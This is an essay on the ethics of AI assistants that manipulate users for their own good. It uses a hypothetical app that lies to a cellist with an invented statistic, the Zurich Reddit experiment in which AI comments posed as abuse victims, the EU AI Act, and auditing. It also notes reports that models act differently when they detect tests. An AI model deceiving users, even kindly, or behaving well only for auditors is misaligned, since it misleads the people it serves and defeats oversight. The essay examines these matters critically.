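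A company that manipulates millions of people can also use that influence to protect its own power, because its users probably include the journalists who might expose it, the officials who might regulate it and the voters who might demand regulation. Theo has no comparable influence over the people who could hold him to account.

Dana has some protection because she can delete the app, and a rival may offer a better one. Similarly, a servant who can change employers has less to fear than one who can't, though he might still prefer not to have a master. But leaving protects Dana only if she can tell that something is wrong and the alternatives are really different. Competition could even make matters worse, because an app that frightens people into playing might win customers from an honest one.

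Consulting several assistants may not give Dana much variety either. Parikh compares it to "drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution". It can still be useful: in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people's decisions mostly became more accurate after they consulted three AI advisers. It will not help with mistakes that all three share. Dana could also ask for something unusual, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting made models' answers more varied. But when Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 78 per cent of the answers were durian or rambutan.

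Choice therefore limits the power without removing it, and republicans usually want the powerful to answer to someone. Laukkonen and colleagues discuss several institutions that might achieve this for AI, including audits, ways of settling disputes, and interoperability, which would let people move between systems more easily. If outsiders could inspect the company's messages and force it to stop sending some of them, there would be a check on its power, and the complaint about domination would be much weaker.

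### What is good about scale

In the worked example, the assistant still steers 11.4 million people a week towards something good, nineteen for each person it steers wrong. Many of those 11.4 million may have no Theo. If a well-timed fib would get a widower to see a doctor about his chest pain, the fact that it would also work on a million other widowers seems to count in its favour.

The assistant might also be wrong less often than friends. If friends erred 15 per cent of the time, they would harm 1.8 million people a week, three times as many as the assistant. Someone would then have to think shared mistakes are much worse than separate ones to prefer the friends.

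An inspector can test one assistant by sending it the same question from a thousand invented users, and the company can correct a fault for everyone overnight. Nobody can audit 12 million friendships. If the assistant's mistakes harm up to 600,000 people a week and are found and stopped after four weeks, they will have harmed at most 2.4 million people. Friends who caused harm at a rate of 600,000 people a week could harm more than ten times as many in a year, and no one could stop them.

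Friends also have their own reasons for meddling. Theo may want someone to play duets with, or he may be lonely now that Dana spends her evenings on Portuguese. The company has no stake in whether she plays the cello or takes up pottery.

This strong case defeats any simple claim that more reach means more harm, but several parts of it depend on things the company controls. An inspector can't correct anything if the company won't let her in. She can easily show that a statistic is false, but it is much harder to show that too many people are taking up the cello. The company also does want Dana to keep paying. Theo's selfishness affects Dana, and other friends' selfishness pushes people in other directions, but the company's interest pushes all its users the same way.

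An audit of this kind would also leave the company manipulating 12 million people a week, even if it reduced the error rate to zero.

### Is each message worse?

Suppose Dana gets the false warning about missing a fourth day of cello practice from an app with forty users, or from one with 40 million. The lie is the same in both cases, and in most respects so is her complaint. Any complaint about lies told to other users belongs to those users.

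Scale can make the message itself worse by removing one of the ordinary ways of catching a lie. In the larger case, Dana might mention the warning to Ruth, who has received it from the same assistant and might say she has heard it too. That would look like confirmation, but it is the same lie repeated. Dana may also resent the larger company's power over her, but she could resent that even if it had never sent her anything.

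Scale mainly raises the stakes of benevolent manipulation. It multiplies the good and the harm, and it creates dangers to variety and freedom that don't exist when one friend tells one lie. Similarly, a doctor may give a patient a fluoride tablet after a short conversation, but a water company needs trials, public permission and regular tests to put fluoride in a city's supply, even though a million other people drinking the same water doesn't make any one glass more dangerous.

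## Is it worse when the influence cannot be seen?

Dana never sees the draft messages that the practice app's assistant rejected. All she gets is a friendly warning that players who miss a fourth day almost never come back, and nothing in it tells her that an honest message about a local quartet scored lower. Many people think a kind influence is worse when it is hidden like this. But hiddenness, or opacity, can mean three things:

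- Dana doesn't notice that the assistant is steering her, or doesn't see how.
- Outsiders can't observe what it says to her, because the conversation is private and the assistant writes for her alone.
- The developers can't fully explain why it said what it did.

### Hidden from whom?

Human manipulators have always hidden things from their targets. Theo's lie about the dying teacher would have failed if Dana had known it was a lie, so the assistant is no worse than Theo in this respect.

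His conversation with her was private too, and he left no record of it. But Dana might have repeated the story to someone who had met her teacher at the market that morning. Messages tailored to one person are harder to check this way. If the assistant talks to Dana about her teacher and plays on Ruth's worries about her health, they could compare notes for an hour without noticing that it was doing the same thing to both.

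Even a friend reading over Dana's shoulder might see nothing wrong. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that when an AI speaks like a caring friend, the harm tends to lie in the pattern of the relationship. Each reply can be warm and sensible, but together they can gradually make other people's company feel like an effort.

Theo can't fully explain himself either. People are often wrong about their own motives, and no neuroscientist could trace his lie back through his brain. Still, he can say roughly why he told it, and Dana can ask him awkward questions and watch his face. If she asks the assistant why it warned her, it will give a plausible answer, but that answer may have little to do with the process that selected the message. An engineer could tell her that the warning had the highest predicted score without knowing why the scoring model predicted it would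 work on her.

Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Introduction and overview of chapters*, note that Emilia exposes Iago to Othello, and that when a person manipulates us, we usually know who did it. Online manipulation rarely comes to light in this way. People who do learn of it often feel confused, powerless or tired of scandals, whereas they might have been angry at a human manipulator.

### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

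Some philosophers think hiddenness is part of what makes an influence manipulative. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily notice. They argue that once we know someone is trying to influence us, we can take that into account when we decide. If we don't know, that person's plan affects our decision without our having a chance to consider it.

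On this account, an influence can be manipulative even if its end is good. In an example Susser and colleagues use elsewhere, you love martinis but agree that you shouldn't spend the evening drinking them. Your friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know you will see them, and you decide not to drink. You have made the better decision by your own standards, but Susser and colleagues say your friends have manipulated you.

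Guilt trips are the standard objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows a case from Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father Mike thinks the city is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels terrible and cancels. Mike means well, and Janice can know what he is doing, but most of us would still call it manipulation.

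Susser and colleagues reply that open pressure of this kind isn't manipulation. They say that Mike coerced Janice if she couldn't resist it, and merely moved her with a bad reason if she could. But pressure that someone could resist can still spoil the way she decides. Janice may see that the guilt is out of proportion and still give in because she can't bear another day of it. Her reason is a bad one, but she has it because her father spent the weekend making her feel guilty.

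The definition also implies that a person who sees through the trick hasn't been manipulated. Klenk objects that whether someone manipulates should depend on what he does, not on how alert his victim is. If the victim could have prevented the manipulation by noticing it, she might seem partly at fault, and governments might try to educate the public when they ought to restrain manipulators. Requiring only that manipulators *try* to hide their influence would still exclude Mike, who doesn't try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses another version, in which manipulators have to hide only their intention, but adolescents who pressure a friend to smoke make their intention plain.

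Knowing about an influence does not always protect people from it. Klenk imagines Zaire, an expert in online marketing who has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why they are there and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts.

Manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, but it may be worse when it is. Similarly, robbery doesn't require a mask, but a mask makes the robber harder to catch.

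### What Dana can't do if she doesn't know

Suppose the assistant infers from Dana's messages that she is lonely on Sundays. It starts mentioning quartets whenever she sounds low, and every quartet it mentions is real.

If the assistant had told Dana what it was doing, she could have tried to resist. Someone who favours kind manipulation may see this as a reason to say nothing, since she would only be resisting something good for her. But the assistant may be wrong about that and, as with Theo's lie, secrecy keeps it from finding out from Dana herself. She might have explained that the viola player in the local quartet is her ex-husband. A friend who suggested the quartet openly would soon hear about him. The assistant would see only that she still hadn't joined, and might conclude that she needed more encouragement.

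Dana also can't approve of something she doesn't know about. If she joins a quartet and loves it, the company can't infer from her gratitude whether she minds an app that waits for her to sound sad.

These losses are smaller when the secret is short-lived or easy to discover. Friends planning a surprise party keep it quiet for only a week. A diner who wonders why the salad is at eye level can look round the cafeteria and work it out. To discover the assistant's timing, Dana would have to reread months of her own messages and know roughly what to look for. Susser and colleagues are therefore right to emphasise influences that people couldn't *easily* become aware of, even if hiddenness doesn't belong in the definition of manipulation.

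An influence can be open and still be wrong. Mike's guilt trip gives Janice every chance to argue back, but it may hurt her more than a discreet nudge would have. If someone admits to a hidden influence afterwards, it is too late for the target to resist, but she can still object, correct a mistake and decide whether she approves. This is one reason why researchers who deceive participants normally have to tell them later.

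### The secret experiment on Reddit

On Change My View, a Reddit forum, people post their opinions and invite others to argue against them. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there, 1,783 of them according to The Decoder, without telling users, moderators or Reddit. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes some of the identities the accounts assumed, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

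The researchers also had an AI model go through users' past posts and guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics to make the replies more effective. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes their instructions to the model, which falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent" and that the model didn't need to worry about ethics or privacy.

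The researchers' aims were respectable. A university spokeswoman said that the wider project was investigating whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate (Ho, 2025, in the Washington Post). The team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), begins with the danger that malicious people could use AI to manipulate public opinion. The researchers argued that the setting was ethical because the forum's users ask for arguments against their views.

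The researchers claimed that the AI was three to six times as successful as humans at changing people's minds, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The Decoder reports that comments tailored to individual users did best, with a success rate of 18 per cent, which would put human commenters at about 3 per cent. It also reports that users didn't notice the AI.

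These figures call for some caution. The University of Melbourne's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* objects that the study lacked controls for other bots, trolls and deleted posts. It also says the researchers had approval for arguments based on values but switched to personalised replies without asking for approval again.

Most users learned about the experiment in April 2025, when the moderators announced it. The announcement drew over 1,500 comments, many about trust. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, asked whether people would still believe they were talking to each other, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first.

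The university initially defended the project. It had given the lead researcher a formal warning, but it told the moderators that the study yielded important insights at minimal risk, so suppressing it would be disproportionate. After the outcry, the university said its ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. It added that this advice wasn't binding, and it promised stricter reviews. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers apologised and said they wouldn't publish.

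The researchers had a point about the forum, since its users had asked people to challenge their opinions. But the users hadn't agreed to the use of invented witnesses to do it. Readers give weight to a trauma counsellor's story because they think the writer has done the work and met the patients. A statement from researchers in the AI Incident Database similarly rejects the belief that intentions in the public interest justify ignoring what researchers owe to participants.

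The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons that people studied without their consent should get an explanation as soon as possible and a chance to withdraw their data. That seems the least the researchers owed them, but it wouldn't undo everything. Suppose a woman had changed her mind about how courts should treat abuse victims because of a counsellor who never existed. She could withdraw her data in a minute, but she would still have to work out what she now believed and why.

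### Does a label help?

The researchers said that disclosing the use of AI would have made their study unfeasible. But experiments suggest that labeling a message as AI-written does little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that the message was written by an AI, others that it was written by a human expert, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. More than 90% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far people's opinions moved or how accurate they thought the message was.

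The same seems to be true of conversations. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts would reject. GPT-4o reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people recognised it as an AI. A label might even add to an AI's influence. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025), which reports on research at Stanford, suggests that people may find arguments more credible from an AI when they would ignore them from a human.

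This isn't necessarily bad, because a sound argument is just as sound if a machine wrote it. But a label doesn't help people recognize unsound arguments either. Someone who learns that an AI supplied a statistic still doesn't know whether it is true or why the AI included it.

Labels matter much more when the speaker is part of the evidence. Readers would have had no reason to believe a comment that began "as a survivor of sexual assault" if a label above it had said that an AI wrote it. This puts the Zurich researchers in an awkward position. If their comments worked as arguments, disclosure might have cost them little persuasion. If the comments worked as testimony, the persuasion depended on lies. (The researchers did have another reason to keep quiet, which was that the forum doesn't allow AI comments at all.)

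Dana already knows that her assistant is an AI, so she would learn nothing from an AI label. It would be more useful for the company to tell her what the assistant is trying to get her to do and how it chose its message. The company might lose little by telling her, since open nudges often work about as well as hidden ones. If the company would be too embarrassed to tell her, it probably shouldn't send the message.

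### Transparency as a tactic

Even a fuller explanation may not prevent manipulation. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, discusses Hao Wang's argument about FICO, a credit-scoring algorithm that over 90 per cent of American lenders use. The public can find out what kinds of data go into a score. Wang thinks that when borrowers learn that paying on time counts in their favour, they gradually come to see this standard as natural and stop asking whether the system is fair. He concludes that transparency can manipulate people by exploiting a vulnerability.

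Klenk isn't convinced by this explanation. He argues that following norms is an ordinary human trait, and that if the scoring is unfair, the scoring is at fault, not the information about it. But he agrees that transparency can be manipulative, because on his own account manipulation depends on why someone chose the method. Suppose a company explains its algorithm in a video. It isn't manipulating anyone if it chose video because people understand videos better, but it is if it only wanted to make a good impression, even if the viewers happen to learn something.

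That seems harsh on a clear and truthful video. Klenk's argument is more convincing when a company designs a notice to keep people from asking questions. Suppose the practice app tests ten disclosures and keeps "Personalised with care for your musical journey" because users who see it are the least likely to open the settings. The sentence may be true, but it doesn't help Dana judge what the assistant is doing. The company could instead ask users afterwards what the assistant had been trying to get them to do, and keep the wording that produced the most correct answers.

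### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation, and the ban has applied since February 2025. Under Article 5(1)(a), nobody may market, put into service or use an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques beyond people's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Its objective or its effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
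- It thereby causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- It does so in a way that causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The next clause, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it also requires significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

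The ban can cover influence that isn't hidden. The Act's preamble mentions techniques that people are aware of but can't control or resist, which might describe the advertisements that follow Zaire around.

The false warning to Dana arguably meets the first three conditions. It deceives her about something relevant to her choice, and without it she would have stayed on the sofa. But an evening of Bach doesn't significantly harm her, so Article 5 doesn't forbid the message.

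The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the prohibited practices discuss a similar case, in which a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer users towards a healthier lifestyle and away from habits such as smoking. The guidelines conclude that the chatbot isn't likely to cause significant harm, because they treat the discomfort of quitting as temporary and outweighed by the long-term benefits. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means.

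Article 5 therefore permits a good deal of benevolent manipulation, provided that it does people no serious harm. If a diet app tricked its users into eating less and some of them developed anorexia, the company could be breaking the law even if it meant to improve their health.

The ban is narrower than most moral objections to manipulation, since hardly any philosopher thinks that manipulation is wrong only when it does harm. That may be sensible in a law with such heavy fines. Theo broke no law when he lied to Dana, and few of us would want the police to have got involved. Other rules may cover some of what Article 5 leaves out. EU consumer law prohibits misleading claims that get customers to pay for things, and another article of the AI Act requires companies to design their systems so that people know when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. But a company that treated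 Article 5 as a complete list of the wrong ways to manipulate people would see nothing wrong with sending Dana the warning.

### The records that Theo never kept

In one respect, an AI system's influence is much easier to examine than Theo's. He kept no transcript, and nobody can rerun his conversation with Dana to see what he would have said if she had damaged tendons. An auditor with access to the assistant could read the log, rerun the conversation with a sore wrist added to Dana's history, and see whether the message changed. This would test fairly directly whether the assistant's influence tracks her reasons.

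If the company stored the rejected drafts and their scores, the auditor could also see that an honest message had been available but was rejected in favor of one with an invented statistic. Courts rarely get such good evidence about what a person was thinking. Some developers also publish rules against manipulating users, which would give her a standard to check the messages against.

This is a strong answer to the complaint that outsiders can't see what is going on. It also partly answers the complaint that developers can't explain their systems, because we can learn a lot about what a system responds to without understanding its inner workings.

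However, audits have limits. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so the assistant might behave well for the auditor and badly for Dana. Auditing logs of real conversations would avoid that problem, but the logs contain whatever Dana has confided to the assistant, and she may not want a stranger to read it, even to protect her. An auditor who checks messages one at a time could also miss the kind of pattern that Xu and colleagues describe.

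The auditor must also know what to look for. The Zurich researchers said they had reviewed every comment by hand to make sure it wasn't harmful, but they still let the invented rape victim through. The whole deception was visible to them, and they evidently didn't count it as a harm.

Even a good audit doesn't let Dana object to anything if only the auditor reads it. The company could give her the same information by adding a button beside each message to show the rejected drafts and their scores. If she had pressed it on the evening of the warning, she would have learned about the quartet.
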